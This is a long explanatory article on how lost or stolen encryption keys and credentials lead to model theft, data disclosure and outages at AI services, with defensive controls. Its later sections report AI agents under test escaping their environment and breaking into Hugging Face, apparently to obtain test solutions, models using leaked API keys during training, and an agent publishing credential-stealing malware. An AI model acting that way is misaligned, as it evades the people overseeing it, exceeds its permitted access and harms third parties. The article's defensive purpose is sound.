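# Key compromise in AI systems: how stolen or lost encryption keys lead to model theft, data disclosure and denial of service, and how to prevent each

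## The keys an AI service depends on, and what it means to lose one

A cryptographic key is a short string of random bits that controls who can read data or prove that they wrote it. Companies that run artificial intelligence (AI) models as online services hold many keys. Some encrypt the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Other keys protect the training data, users' conversations and the connections between machines. Key compromise means an unauthorised party has copied a key, can use it without copying it, or can destroy it or withhold it from its owner. The main consequences are model theft, disclosure of sensitive data and denial of service, which means customers can no longer use the service.

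The examples throughout use one invented AI service. Its model has 1 trillion weights (also called parameters) of 2 bytes each, which take up 2 terabytes (TB). The service also holds 5 petabytes (PB), or 5,000 TB, of training and user data, and it has 10,000 business customers.

### Encryption and signing

Encryption turns readable data, the plaintext, into ciphertext that looks like random noise. In symmetric encryption, the same key encrypts and decrypts. If P is the plaintext, K the key and C the ciphertext, then encryption is C = E(K, P) and decryption is P = D(K, C). The procedures E and D are public, so secrecy depends entirely on K. The most common cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard, accepts keys of up to 256 bits (32 bytes). There are about 10^77 possible 256-bit keys, far too many to try them all.

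Symmetric encryption is fast enough for terabytes of data, but both parties need the same secret before they start. Public-key encryption removes that requirement. Each party has a pair of mathematically related keys and publishes one of them. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. The method is slow, so two machines opening a connection typically use public-key techniques to agree on a shared key, then switch to symmetric encryption for the traffic.

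A key pair can also prove where a message came from. The sender computes a short digest of the message and combines it with the private key to produce a signature, which anyone can check with the public key. If a single character of the message changes, the check fails. A private key used this way is called a signing key. It does not hide the message. Its loss matters because computers accept signed login tokens, install signed programs, and trust certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a given website or machine. A thief with the key that signs login tokens can log in as any user, including one with permission to decrypt the weights.

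### Envelope encryption

Suppose the example service encrypts its 2 TB of weights with a single 32-byte key. It now has to keep that key somewhere. If the key sits beside the file, whoever steals the file gets both. The usual solution is envelope encryption, which uses two layers of keys:

1. A program generates a random data key, the key that directly encrypts a file or record, and encrypts the weights with it.
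2. The program sends the data key to a key management service, a system that stores keys and uses them on request for callers it has authorised. The service encrypts the data key under a wrapping key, whose only job is to encrypt data keys, and returns the result, known as a wrapped key.
3. The program stores the wrapped key next to the encrypted weights and erases the readable data key from memory.
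4. When a server needs to load the model, it sends the wrapped key to the key management service. The service checks the server's permission, unwraps the data key and sends it back, and the server decrypts the weights.

Many cloud key services merge the first two steps by generating the data key themselves and returning it in both readable and wrapped form. The wrapping key usually stays inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys internally and is built not to release them. But the data key still leaves the module every time a server starts, and the decrypted weights then sit in that server's memory. Some operators therefore release the data key only after attestation, a hardware-signed statement identifying the machine requesting the key and the software it has loaded.

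Two layers also make routine key rotation faster. Rotation replaces a key with a new one for future use. To rotate a wrapping key, the operator can leave the data untouched and rewrap the data keys, which means encrypting the same data keys under the new wrapping key. If the example service has one data key per customer, the operator rewraps 10,000 keys of 32 bytes each, or 320 kilobytes. Re-encryption, which means decrypting the data and encrypting it again under new data keys, would involve all 5 PB, and just reading that much over a link of 10 gigabits per second takes about 46 days. However, rewrapping does not protect against a thief who already has the data keys, because it leaves them unchanged.

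This arrangement concentrates risk, since a single wrapping key may protect thousands of data keys. *Implementing CCM* (2025), from the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for cloud computing, gives a simpler example of the problem. A hypothetical healthcare start-up stores patient data from several hospitals. It keeps each customer's records in a separate database and rotates its key every year, but it encrypts everything under one key, so a single compromise puts every hospital's patients at risk. The Alliance recommends a separate, customer-managed key for each client's database. Separate data keys alone would help less, because anyone able to use a wrapping key that covers all of them could still open every database.

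### Three forms of key compromise

A thief can use a copied key anywhere without leaving a trace on the owner's systems. The thief also needs the ciphertext, but can steal the two in either order. Someone who took an encrypted backup last year can open it with a key stolen today. Revocation, declaring a key or credential invalid so that systems stop accepting it, does not protect files the thief already has, because the thief can decrypt them without any system accepting the key.

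An intruder may instead be able to use a key without copying it. The hardware security module in the example service will not release the wrapping key, but an intruder who can get the module to unwrap a data key does not need the wrapping key itself. This form of compromise is easier to contain, because the key management service can log each request and the owner can cut off the intruder's access. However, cutting off access does not protect any data key the intruder has already received, which is a copied key with all the consequences of the first form.

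Destroying or withholding a key locks out the owner without revealing anything to the intruder. If the only copy of a wrapping key is lost, every file that depends on it becomes unreadable, even though the disks are intact. An intruder can get the same effect by changing permissions so that the key management service rejects the owner's programs, and can then demand money to restore access. The outage may be delayed, because servers that already have the weights in memory keep serving customers until they restart and have to request their data keys again.

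The harm depends on what the key decrypts and what the intruder is permitted to do with it. Reading the weights is model theft, reading conversations or training records is data disclosure, and deleting a key can cause denial of service. Permission to decrypt usually does not include permission to delete keys, and an administrator who can delete a key may not be allowed to decrypt with it, so one stolen account may not lead to all three harms. Because a symmetric key can also encrypt, an intruder who has the data key for the weights and can write to storage could replace the model with an altered one that decrypts without error. Signing the weights with a separate key would expose the swap.

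### Why a stolen credential can do as much damage as a stolen key

Programs in a cloud hold credentials and rarely hold wrapping keys. Credentials are passwords, tokens or API keys that a service accepts as proof of permission. API keys don't encrypt anything and are closer to passwords for programs. The key management service checks the credential sent with each request and the permissions attached to it. If a thief presents a valid token from somewhere the rules allow, the request looks the same as one from the program that owns the token.

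An intruder who copies the token of one model server in the example service can steal the model. A model server has to read the encrypted weights and unwrap their data key, so its token carries both permissions. The intruder downloads the 2 TB file, which takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, and sends the wrapped key to the key management service, which returns the data key. The intruder can then decrypt the weights on their own computers. In the key service's log, the theft may appear as one successful decryption request, much like the entry for a server starting up.

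A bare key would have been less useful to this intruder, who would still have had to find the ciphertext. The attack takes even fewer steps when the storage service handles encryption itself, as some do. The service decrypts each file for any caller with the right permissions, so the intruder downloads plaintext without ever seeing a key. For the defender, credentials have the advantage that they can expire and that the owner can revoke them or restrict them to certain networks, but this no longer helps once the thief has the plaintext or the data key.

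### The AI Controls Matrix and imitation through queries

The three harms have counterparts in the AI Controls Matrix (AICM), a catalogue of safeguards published by the Cloud Security Alliance. The first version, described in *AI Controls Matrix v1* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025), contained 243 control objectives, or security requirements. It classified them by type of control, who is responsible for them, layer of the system, stage of the model's life and category of threat. The current total is 247 objectives in 18 domains, according to *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026). One domain covers cryptography and key management, and its 21 controls include one specifically for key compromise.

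The security company ReversingLabs lists the nine threat categories in the first version of the matrix: model manipulation, data poisoning, sensitive data disclosure, model theft, failure or malfunction of the model or service, insecure supply chain, insecure apps and plugins, denial of service, and loss of governance or compliance. Based on how keys work, model theft, sensitive data disclosure and denial of service match the three paths from a lost key. The threat mapping in the matrix's spreadsheet shows which categories the Alliance itself assigns to its key-compromise control, and an organisation that reports against the matrix should use those.

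Encryption cannot prevent every kind of model theft. ReversingLabs' definition covers both unauthorised access to a model and replication of one, and replication does not require the weights. An imitator can open an ordinary customer account, send the model many questions, record the answers and train another model to give similar ones. Better key management would not slow the imitator down, because the service itself decrypts the weights to answer customers' questions and the imitator never needs a key. Limiting the number of queries and monitoring for unusual patterns of use might slow this kind of theft.

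A thief who takes the weights gets the model itself, can run it without limit and can retrain it to remove its safeguards, whereas someone who imitates a model by querying it gets only an approximation and has to pay for the queries and for training the new model. The research organisation RAND calls the weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work because they are the product of large investments in data, algorithms and computing power.

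Weights can also leak from places where no key protects them. OWASP, a security foundation, classifies threats by where the attack takes place. It lists theft of parameters from a live system, for instance by breaking into the network and reading a file, separately from theft from the engineering environment, such as a data scientist's version management system. If the data scientist's copy is in plaintext, a wrapping key in the production system does not protect it, however strong that key is.

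### The states of a key

An operator needs to know what a key may still be used for at each stage of its life, especially after something has gone wrong. The standard vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker, 2020) distinguishes six key states.

| State | Situation | May it protect new data (encrypt, sign)? | May it process existing data (decrypt, verify)? |
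|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation | Generated, not yet authorised for use | No | No, apart from tests that the holder really has the key |
| Active | In authorised use | Yes, if the key's purpose includes it | Yes, if the key's purpose includes it |
| Suspended | Temporarily out of use, for example during an investigation | No | Possibly, for data protected before the suspension, at the user's risk |
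| Deactivated | Past its period of use | No | Yes, where someone still needs the old data |
| Compromised | Exposed to an unauthorised party, or suspected to be | No | Only under tightly controlled conditions |
| Destroyed | No longer exists, though records about it may | No | No |

This scheme comes from Revision 5 of the document, the latest final version listed on NIST's *Key Management* page in December 2025. That month, Barker and Barker (2025) released a draft of Revision 6 for comment. Among other changes, the draft adds algorithms designed to resist quantum computers and a section on how to store keys, and it treats keys for storage separately from keys for setting up connections.

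NIST's compromised state is narrower than key compromise as defined at the start, because it covers only exposure. A key that an intruder has deleted is in the destroyed state, and one that an intruder has disabled may look like any other suspended key. Distinguishing an attack from maintenance therefore requires a record of who changed the key's state and on whose authority.

Controls in the AICM follow the same life cycle. For the first state, Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) recommends that new keys start out disabled and that several people approve their activation when a model goes into service. The guidelines also recommend automatically suspending keys tied to a compromised model or dataset, to prevent unauthorised access during the investigation, and assessing the risk before reactivating them. In the example service, if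 the operator suspends the wrapping key for the weights and also blocks decryption, no server can load the model, and the operator has caused an outage. The operator has to decide in advance how much suspicion justifies suspending the key this way.

Deactivated keys are easy to neglect. They no longer encrypt new data, but they can still decrypt old backups, so a thief who copies one can read whatever it once protected. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) asks auditors to confirm that archived keys are stored separately from active ones, that only designated roles can access them, and that each access is formally approved and logged.

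The owner of a compromised key usually still needs it, because re-encrypting data under a new key means first decrypting it with the old one. The Alliance's key-compromise control likewise keeps such a key for decryption. An operator who destroys the key as soon as the theft is discovered loses the data still encrypted under it, while the thief's copy continues to work, because a key's state affects only the systems that check it. The owner can safely destroy the key once nothing they want to keep depends on it, and they can establish that only with a record of what each key decrypts.

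## Listing the keys and working out what each one opens

A key inventory is a list of an organisation's keys that records what each one protects and who can use it. The operator needs it to work out what a thief can read after stealing a key, or which files have become unreadable after a key is deleted. Barker and Barker's draft revision of the NIST recommendation requires an entry for every long-term key. Keys that last only for one connection do not need their own entries. NIST had already added inventory management to its guidance in Revision 5.

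### What to record

Each inventory entry in Barker and Barker's scheme lists the key's owner, or the parties who share it, and its type, algorithm, length, use and expiry date. The entry also includes a reference to the key, such as an identifier, but leaves out the key itself unless the inventory is also the key backup. This keeps anyone who copies the inventory from getting the keys too. The Cloud Security Alliance's auditing guidelines add the key's current status and the models or datasets associated with it.

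An entry should also list any other keys that the key opens. Suppose the example service has one wrapping key for the weights and another that all 10,000 customers share. The shared key directly encrypts only 320 KB of data keys, but those data keys open 5 PB of files. Without that link in the inventory, the shared key would look unimportant.

The operator can build the inventory in five steps:

1. List everything that depends on a key: weights, training data, conversations, backups, connections, logins and software releases.
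2. Match the encrypted files to the keys. The wrapped key beside a file usually comes with an identifier for its wrapping key, which the operator can look up in a list exported from the key management service. A file with no listed key needs an explanation, and so does a key with no files.
3. List every person and program with permission to decrypt with each key, delete it or change its permissions, including those who get the permission through a group.
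4. Search for copies outside the key management service, for example in source code, configuration files and staff password managers.
5. Record each certificate when it is new. Barker and Barker attribute significant outages to certificates that nobody recorded. When one expires or its private key leaks, staff may not know which machine uses it.

The table applies these steps to the example service. TLS (Transport Layer Security) is the protocol that encrypts connections between customers and the service. The replacement times are rough estimates for a prepared team with a single 10-gigabit-per-second link.

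| Key | Where it lives | Who can use it | What else an attacker needs | Harm | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight data keys | Wrapped, beside the encrypted weights; readable in the memory of model servers | Model servers | The encrypted 2 TB file | Model theft | About an hour to re-encrypt, plus server restarts |
| Wrapping keys | Hardware security module | Programs with permission to decrypt; administrators who can disable or delete keys | To read data, the wrapped data keys and the ciphertext; to cause an outage, only permission to disable or delete | All three | Minutes to rewrap 10,000 data keys; at least 46 days to re-encrypt 5 PB if the intruder may have unwrapped them |
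| Customer-data keys | Wrapped, beside each customer's files; readable in the memory of application servers | Application servers | That customer's encrypted files | Data disclosure | About 15 minutes per customer |
| Backup keys | Key management service in a separate account, with an offline copy | Backup program and recovery staff | A copy of the backup | Data disclosure or model theft; denial of service if the key and the original data are both gone | Minutes for new backups, weeks to re-encrypt old ones |
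| TLS private keys | Servers that accept customers' connections | Web server software | A position on the network from which to redirect or intercept connections | Data disclosure | Minutes with automatic renewal, days by hand |
| Token-signing keys | Login service, preferably in a hardware security module | Login service | A network route to the service and the name of a useful account | All three, depending on the account | Hours, and all users have to log in again |
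| Code-signing keys | Hardware security module attached to the build system | Release system | A way to get an altered program onto the servers | All three | Days to re-sign software and remove the old key from every machine's trusted list |
| Attestation keys | Inside the server's processor | The processor itself | The encrypted weights or data, the wrapped data key and a credential that the key management service accepts | Model theft or data disclosure | Hours to block affected machines; weeks or longer for the manufacturer to fix them |
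| Credentials for the key management service | Server memory, configuration files, staff laptops | Any program or person with a copy | The ciphertext and wrapped keys, which the same credential may also reach | Model theft or data disclosure with permission to decrypt; denial of service with permission to delete | Minutes |

Token-signing, code-signing and attestation keys decrypt no files, but a thief can use them to get other systems to release keys or plaintext.

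Some keys are much harder to replace than others. Barker and Barker's examples of difficult or expensive cases include a wrapping key that many parties share, a key that protects many stored keys, and the private key that a certificate authority uses to sign certificates. If such a key is compromised, the operator has to immediately warn everyone who relies on it, so the inventory needs their contact details. Recovery can be fairly simple and cheap when a key protects only one party's local data.

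### The two-condition rule

A stolen encryption key exposes data only if the attacker also gets the ciphertext. For the weights, RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* accordingly recommends both encryption and restricted access. Let C mean that an attacker gets the ciphertext and K that the attacker can use its key. The chance of exposure is:

P(C and K) = P(C) × P(K given C)

P(K given C) is the chance that an attacker who already has the ciphertext can also use the key. Theft of the ciphertext and theft of the key are rarely independent, because one stolen laptop or cloud account can lead to both. Multiplying P(C) by the overall chance of losing the key therefore rarely gives the correct chance of losing both.

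Suppose the example service has a 2% chance per year of losing the encrypted weights and a 2% chance per year of an intruder gaining use of the key that decrypts them. If the two events were independent, the chance of both happening in the same year would be 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or once in 2,500 years.

Now suppose a single cloud role (a named set of permissions that programs can take on) can both read the storage and call decrypt. Model servers, backup programs and copying tools all use this role, and every theft of the ciphertext uses it too. An attacker who gets the file can then always get the key, so P(K given C) is 1 and the risk is 0.02 × 1 = 0.02, or once in 50 years, which is 50 times higher than the estimate that assumed independence.

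The operator then splits the permissions. Backup programs and copying tools can still read the encrypted file but can no longer call decrypt, which they never needed. If one in ten attackers who get the ciphertext now also get the key, the annual risk falls to 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, or once in 500 years. This is ten times lower than with the single role but still five times higher than the independent estimate, because an attacker who is already inside the network can more easily find another credential.

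Splitting permissions is most useful for programs and people who need only one of them. It cannot protect a model server, which needs both. csf.tools' *CEK-02*, a web copy of guidance for the Alliance's older cloud controls, applies the same principle to staff, recommending that people who manage keys not have access to the data those keys protect. An administrator who can edit permissions should count as having both, since they can grant themselves whichever one they lack.

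### How LastPass lost both halves

LastPass, which sells a password manager, lost customer data in 2022 even though it kept the ciphertext and the keys in separate places. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives a detailed account in *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025). The company kept encrypted backups of its customer database in Amazon's cloud, and anyone downloading them needed both a cloud access key and a storage encryption key. The storage key was stored in encrypted form in a source code repository, and four senior employees kept the key that decrypted it in their work password vaults.

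In August 2022 an intruder copied 14 of LastPass's about 200 repositories and obtained an encrypted storage key, which could not be used without a separate decryption key. LastPass replaced its cloud access keys between 16 and 18 August and believed the storage key was still safe. But on 12 August an intruder, possibly a different one, had used a flaw in media-streaming software to break into the personal computer of one of the four employees who could access the decryption key, and had recorded the employee's master password. On 20 August this intruder exported the employee's work vault, which held both the cloud access key and the decryption key.

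The stolen backup included personal data about roughly 1.6 million UK customers, and the ICO fined LastPass £1,228,283. One vault held both keys the intruder needed, the access key to reach the ciphertext and the decryption key to unlock the storage key. Replacing the access keys did not help, because the intruder exported the vault after the change. The passwords in customers' own vaults stayed encrypted, because the keys to those vaults came from master passwords that LastPass never held.

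An inventory that listed only each key's official location would have missed this connection. The location column has to include every copy of the key, and the operator should check whether any one person or machine has both a key and a way to reach its ciphertext.

### How finely to divide the keys

The operator also has to decide how much data each key protects. The table compares four choices, assuming that the 5 PB divides evenly among customers and that each customer has 1,000 sessions a day.

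| Choice | Number of data keys | What one copied data key opens |
|---|---|---|
| One key for everything | 1 | The weights and all 5 PB |
| One per model | One for each model or version | The weights of that model |
| One per customer | 10,000 | About 0.5 TB |
| One per session | 10 million a day | One conversation |

These choices can be combined. A key per model does not protect customers' data, and dividing one model's weights among many keys adds little protection if every model server can use all of them. Separate keys for different versions are more useful, because the key to an old version does not open the current one. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends version-controlled maps that link keys to particular model files, so that operators can safely change keys or return to an earlier version.

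Some cloud providers use several keys for each customer's data. Google Cloud's *Default encryption* describes splitting data into chunks of up to several gigabytes, each with its own data key, and using a new key whenever a chunk changes. With 4-gigabyte chunks, the example service would have 1.25 million data keys, and a copied key would open less than 1% of one customer's data. However, this varies by product. Google Cloud lists one or more keys per table for its BigQuery database, but the keys for its Pub/Sub messaging service are not unique to a single customer. An operator who relies on a provider's default encryption has to check each product.

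A shared wrapping key can expose all 5 PB even if the data keys are divided. The operator could create 100 wrapping keys, each covering 100 customers, so that each key would expose 50 TB. This limits the damage only if the permissions are divided too. If one application server can use all 100 keys, a thief with its credential can still open everything.

Each key should also have only one purpose. The Alliance's auditing guidelines call for technical controls that would, for example, prevent one key from both signing models and encrypting their outputs. A thief with a key that did both could read the outputs and pass off an altered model as genuine.

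### What finer division costs

More keys mean more calls to the key management service. If every session needs a new data key from the service, 10 million sessions a day require about 116 calls per second on average, and more at busy times. Servers can make fewer calls by keeping data keys in memory and reusing them, but an intruder on the server can then copy more of them. Servers can also calculate session keys from a single customer key without calling the service, but then anyone who steals the customer key can calculate the session keys too.

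Splitting data across more keys also makes it more likely that at least one will be lost. Suppose each key has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of being lost for good. A service with one key has that same chance of losing all its data. With 10,000 keys that fail independently, the chance of losing at least one is about 10% per year, but each loss affects only 0.5 TB. The expected loss is 50 GB per year in both cases. Most operators should prefer the small losses, since they can survive them. But if all 10,000 wrapped keys sit in one database without a backup, one disk failure can destroy them all.

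Recovery is also harder, because to restore a full backup the operator needs the right version of every customer's key and a record of which key goes with which files. Spare copies help, but Barker and Barker warn that each extra copy gives an attacker another place to steal the key. csf.tools' *CEK-07* likewise advises operators to weigh continuity of operations against the risk of exposure when they plan key recovery. The right balance can differ from key to key. The Alliance's guidelines ask model providers to assess the effect of permanently losing a key, which could mean retraining the model if the key protected its weights.

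For the example service, a reasonable starting point is one data key per model version and one per customer, with separate wrapping keys for the weights and for groups of customers. TLS already creates fresh keys for each connection. A separate stored key for every conversation is worth the extra calls and record-keeping only when individual conversations are unusually sensitive.

### How an assessor tests the inventory

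The AI Controls Matrix covers inventories in control CEK-21, where CEK stands for cryptography, encryption and key management. The control requires the key management system to track and report all cryptographic materials and any changes in their status. The Alliance's guidelines for auditors list ten checks, including whether the inventory is complete, whether model keys have separate records from general infrastructure keys, and whether the operator reviews it periodically. An assessor could turn these into practical tests of the example service:

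- **Start from the data.** Pick encrypted files at random and ask the operator to find their data keys and wrapping keys in the inventory. If 1% of files depend on an unlisted key, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.
- **Start from the inventory.** Pick entries at random and check that the key exists, that its status is correct and that its owner still works there.
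- **Compare permissions with use.** Ask who can decrypt one customer's data, then check the answer against both the permission settings and the key service's log. A caller in the log who is missing from the list is a serious finding.
- **Change something.** Suspend a test key and see whether the inventory automatically records the change, its time and its source.
- **Try to alter a record.** Use an ordinary staff account to edit an entry. The attempt should fail, because an intruder who can edit the inventory can hide a key or disguise what it opens.
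- **Rehearse a theft.** Name a wrapping key and ask which data it exposes, whom the operator would notify and how long replacement would take. Staff should be able to answer from the inventory without having to investigate first.

An operator can pass all of these tests and still have an unrecorded copy of a key, because the key management service lists only the keys it manages. The assessor should also scan source code, model containers and configuration files for keys, and ask senior engineers what they keep in their password managers. The search should cover credentials too, because the Alliance's guidelines list API tokens and training-data credentials among the secrets that need a single, documented purpose.

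## How keys and the credentials that unlock them get out

In the cases below, intruders and researchers found keys and credentials in places they could read, or used permissions that were broader than necessary, and none of them had to break a cipher. Security companies call all such material "secrets", including API keys, tokens, passwords and private keys.

### Code, configuration files and notebooks

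A programmer can paste a database password into code, a configuration file or a notebook (a document that mixes code with its saved output). Every copy of the file then contains the password. Deleting the password later does not remove it from the repository, which keeps earlier versions of the file.

The largest count comes from GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). The company, which sells secret-scanning software, searched the 1.94 billion commits (saved changes to code) that developers made public in 2025 on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site. It found 28.65 million new secrets, 34% more than the year before. Of these, 1,275,105 were for AI services, up 81%. GitGuardian identifies some secrets by their fixed format and the rest with machine learning.

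Not every secret it finds still works. The table shows the share that did in five of its samples.

| Where the secrets were | Secrets in the sample | Share that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Public GitHub, secrets that worked in 2022 | Not stated | Over 64% in January 2026 |
| Public configuration files that connect AI models to tools, 2025 | 24,008 | 8.8% when found |
| Private GitLab code servers accidentally open to the internet | 57,000 | 12% |
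| Docker registries (stores of packaged programs) accidentally open to the internet | 23,000 | 15% |
| 6,943 computers infected by one strain of malware | 33,185 | At least 11% |

The 64% covers only secrets that GitGuardian had already confirmed as working, so it is not comparable with the other figures. It shows how rarely owners revoke leaked credentials. GitGuardian says this is because teams have copied the credential into build systems, containers and several repositories, and fear that replacing it will break something.

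Private keys leak the same way. GitGuardian and Google compared a million leaked private keys with public logs of website certificates and matched 4.5% of them to trusted certificates. About half of the matched keys belonged to certificates that were valid when the keys leaked. The companies estimate that leaked keys compromise more than 4,000 website certificates a year. They alerted 600 organisations, and fewer than 10% replied.

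In its *Exposure Report*, the cloud security company Wiz found verified secrets from 65% of the AI companies it examined. These were the firms on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies, except for a few with no presence on GitHub. Wiz searched further than most scanners do, including deleted copies of repositories, the logs of automated builds and employees' personal accounts. One company had leaked a secret despite having no public repositories. At another, a token in a deleted copy opened about 1,000 private models, and employees' keys for an experiment-tracking service exposed the training data of many more models. Almost half of Wiz's warnings failed to reach the company or got no reply.

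GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones, though its customers may not be typical. In 2025, commits that developers made with Anthropic's Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, leaked secrets about twice as often as the average, but by December the rate had fallen to roughly that of human programmers.

The main control is secret scanning, which searches files for known credential formats and random-looking strings. It is most useful on the programmer's computer, where it can block a commit before the secret leaves the machine. It also needs to cover old versions of files, saved notebook output, containers and staff chat. In 2025, 28% of the internal incidents in GitGuardian's data came entirely from tools such as Slack and Jira.

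Operators can test a secret scanner by trying to commit dummy secrets, including a bare 32-byte data key. Cloud tokens often start with a recognisable prefix, but a data key is random bytes, so the scanner has to identify it from the surrounding text. Many scanners also test whether each secret works on the service that issued it, and some teams fix only the leaks whose secrets still work. That policy misses 46% of critical secrets by GitGuardian's own risk scores, and it would miss every data key because there is no service to test one on.

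When a scanner finds a real credential, the owner has to revoke it quickly. The Hacker News (2026) describes a criminal who used AI agents, models that can run programs and call other services, to compromise thousands of credentials in under six hours (*Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours*). *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also disclosed that its models used leaked API keys during training.

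### Training data

Developers train coding models on public code, some of which contains secrets. At GitGuardian's rate of 5.6%, about 56,000 of a million randomly chosen public repositories would contain at least one secret. A model can memorise strings from its training data and repeat them to users, especially strings that occur many times. Training on customers' conversations carries a similar risk, because people paste passwords and configuration files into them when they ask for help. If the example service trained on those conversations, one customer's password could appear in an answer to another customer.

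Operators can keep secrets out of a model by scanning the data before training and replacing each secret with a placeholder. A machine that scans 1 GB per second would need about 58 days for the example service's 5 PB, but 100 such machines would finish in 14 hours. Scanning after training is too late, since there is no simple way to delete one string from a model's weights. The operator can filter the model's answers for strings that look like secrets, but revoking the credential is more reliable. Revocation also works for secrets that the scanner missed at first and detected later.

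### Malware in packages and model files

Most programs include packages that other people wrote, and installing a package can run its code. The Shai-Hulud 2 malware spread through npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. Once installed, it searched the computer for secrets and copied them.

GitGuardian analysed the data stolen from 6,943 machines. About 30% held more than ten secrets, and 5% held more than 100. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as settings files and the caches of programming tools, so deleting one copy would not have helped much. Build servers, which automatically assemble and test software, made up 59% of the machines. They are attractive targets because they often have permission to publish software or change the production system.

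Model files can contain malware too. Some models include program code that runs if the user turns on a setting to trust it when loading the model. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports a case that the security company JFrog found in November 2026. An AI agent had published a fake language model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. The model contained a credential stealer instead of weights. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the stealer ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's API key and database password. Hugging Face disabled the account's 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of other victims.

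Operators can reduce the chance of infection by fixing the exact version of each package, waiting some days before adopting new releases, and refusing to load models that require running their own code. To limit the damage if one of these measures fails, they should install packages and open unfamiliar models on machines that hold no useful secrets. They can check a build server for exposed secrets by running a secret scanner on it during a build, since malware could read whatever the scanner finds.

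### Employees and contractors

Employees and contractors can leak keys deliberately or by accident, though accidental leaks are easier to measure. GitGuardian linked 1,834 critical or highly sensitive leaks on public GitHub to developers at 13 consulting firms. Contractors hold credentials for several clients at once and sometimes use real credentials in demonstrations on their personal accounts.

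Their employers' private systems are also a target. In October 2025 a criminal group copied 570 gigabytes from an internal code server that the software company Red Hat used for its consulting work. According to GitGuardian, the breach affected about 800 organisations, and the stolen client reports contained API keys, database credentials and network settings. A client whose credentials are stolen this way has to replace them. The example service should therefore give each contractor separate credentials that expire with the contract, and list them in its inventory.

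Scanning does little against a malicious employee, who can photograph a key or copy it by hand. It is safer to prevent employees from reading the key. If a hardware security module holds the wrapping key and two people have to approve any export, one dishonest administrator can still misuse the key while employed but cannot take a copy. The operator can test this by asking an administrator to try to export a test key without a second person's approval.

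### Keys hidden inside model weights

An insider could also hide a key in a model that the company is about to publish. *Parameter-Resident Cryptographic Material as an Unscoped Surface for Post-Quantum Migration* (Campbell, 2026) shows that this is possible with a 30-layer neural network that encrypts data using AES-128, the version of the Advanced Encryption Standard with 128-bit keys. The key is stored in the network's biases, the constants that each layer adds to its calculations. Anyone who knows the design can read the key from the file or use the network to encrypt data with that key. The network's output matched the official test values and the correct ciphertext for 10,000 random pairs of plaintext and key.

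Campbell then saved the network in two common file formats and ran two model scanners, Picklescan and ModelScan, with their default settings. Neither reported anything, although both detected a file he knew was malicious. The scanners check the file format for dangerous code and do not examine the weights, so a clean result is not evidence that a model is free of keys.

Campbell built the network deliberately, and further training of the layers that hold the key would damage it. The experiment does not show that any published model contains a hidden key, and he does not claim that one does or that ordinary training could produce one. The practical risk seems small for most operators, because an AES-128 key is only 16 bytes long and an insider who can read it has much easier ways to take it out. Hiding it in a model would mainly appeal to someone whose employer publishes its weights but closely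 monitors every other channel.

Campbell proposes a scanner that searches a model's weights for the structure of known ciphers. It would miss hiding methods that nobody has described yet. Keeping keys inside a hardware security module at all times is a stronger defence, because an insider cannot hide a key they cannot read.

### Over-broad permissions and the Hugging Face intrusion

How much a thief can do with a leaked credential depends on its permissions. GitGuardian's researchers found a flaw at Smithery, which hosts tools for AI models. The flaw exposed a single token with far more permissions than it needed. With it, the researchers could run code on more than 3,000 hosted servers and access the API keys of thousands of customers.

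A larger case followed in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to "several credentials used by our services", including credentials for its cloud and its clusters (groups of servers managed as one). The company later published a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). It believes the agents were trying to get the solutions to the test, according to a summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

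Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026), an analysis by a company that sells access-management software, traces the credentials through the timeline:

| What the intruder obtained | Where it was | What it opened |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud keys and a fixed database password | Settings of a program that processed users' datasets | The password opened an internal database |
| Temporary credentials of a server | A cloud service that the same program could reach | The cluster's control system |
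| 136 keys | One stored object in the cluster | Most of the later steps, including the next two rows |
| A key to the company's private network | Among the 136 | The network, which the intruder's own machines joined 181 times |
| A credential shared by several clusters | Among the 136 | Administrator rights on two clusters within a second, and later on most of the others |
| A token-signing key | Among the stolen secrets | The ability to create valid login tokens |

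The damage was small compared with this access. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets, and the intruder read no customer content except five datasets that appeared to relate to the test. The company saw forged tokens used only on the intruder's own private datasets. It revoked and replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution.

The intruder first got in through flaws in the software that processed datasets. Delinea argues that the intruder never had to defeat a login check, because it read valid credentials, and that is right about the later steps. Better handling of credentials would not have fixed the software flaws, but it could have confined the intruder to one program and one database.

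Two of Hugging Face's decisions potentially made the damage much worse. It stored 136 keys in one object, so anyone with permission to read one key could read them all. It also shared one administrator credential among several clusters, which meant that a single theft gave access to most of them and that it was hard to tell which cluster a request came from.

The example service should give each program its own credential and store each secret separately. To find excess permissions, the operator can compare what each credential allows with how it was used in three months of logs, then remove the unused permissions except those needed for rare tasks such as restoring a backup. The operator should also log in as an ordinary program and confirm that trying to read another program's secrets fails.

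### AI agents that hold secrets

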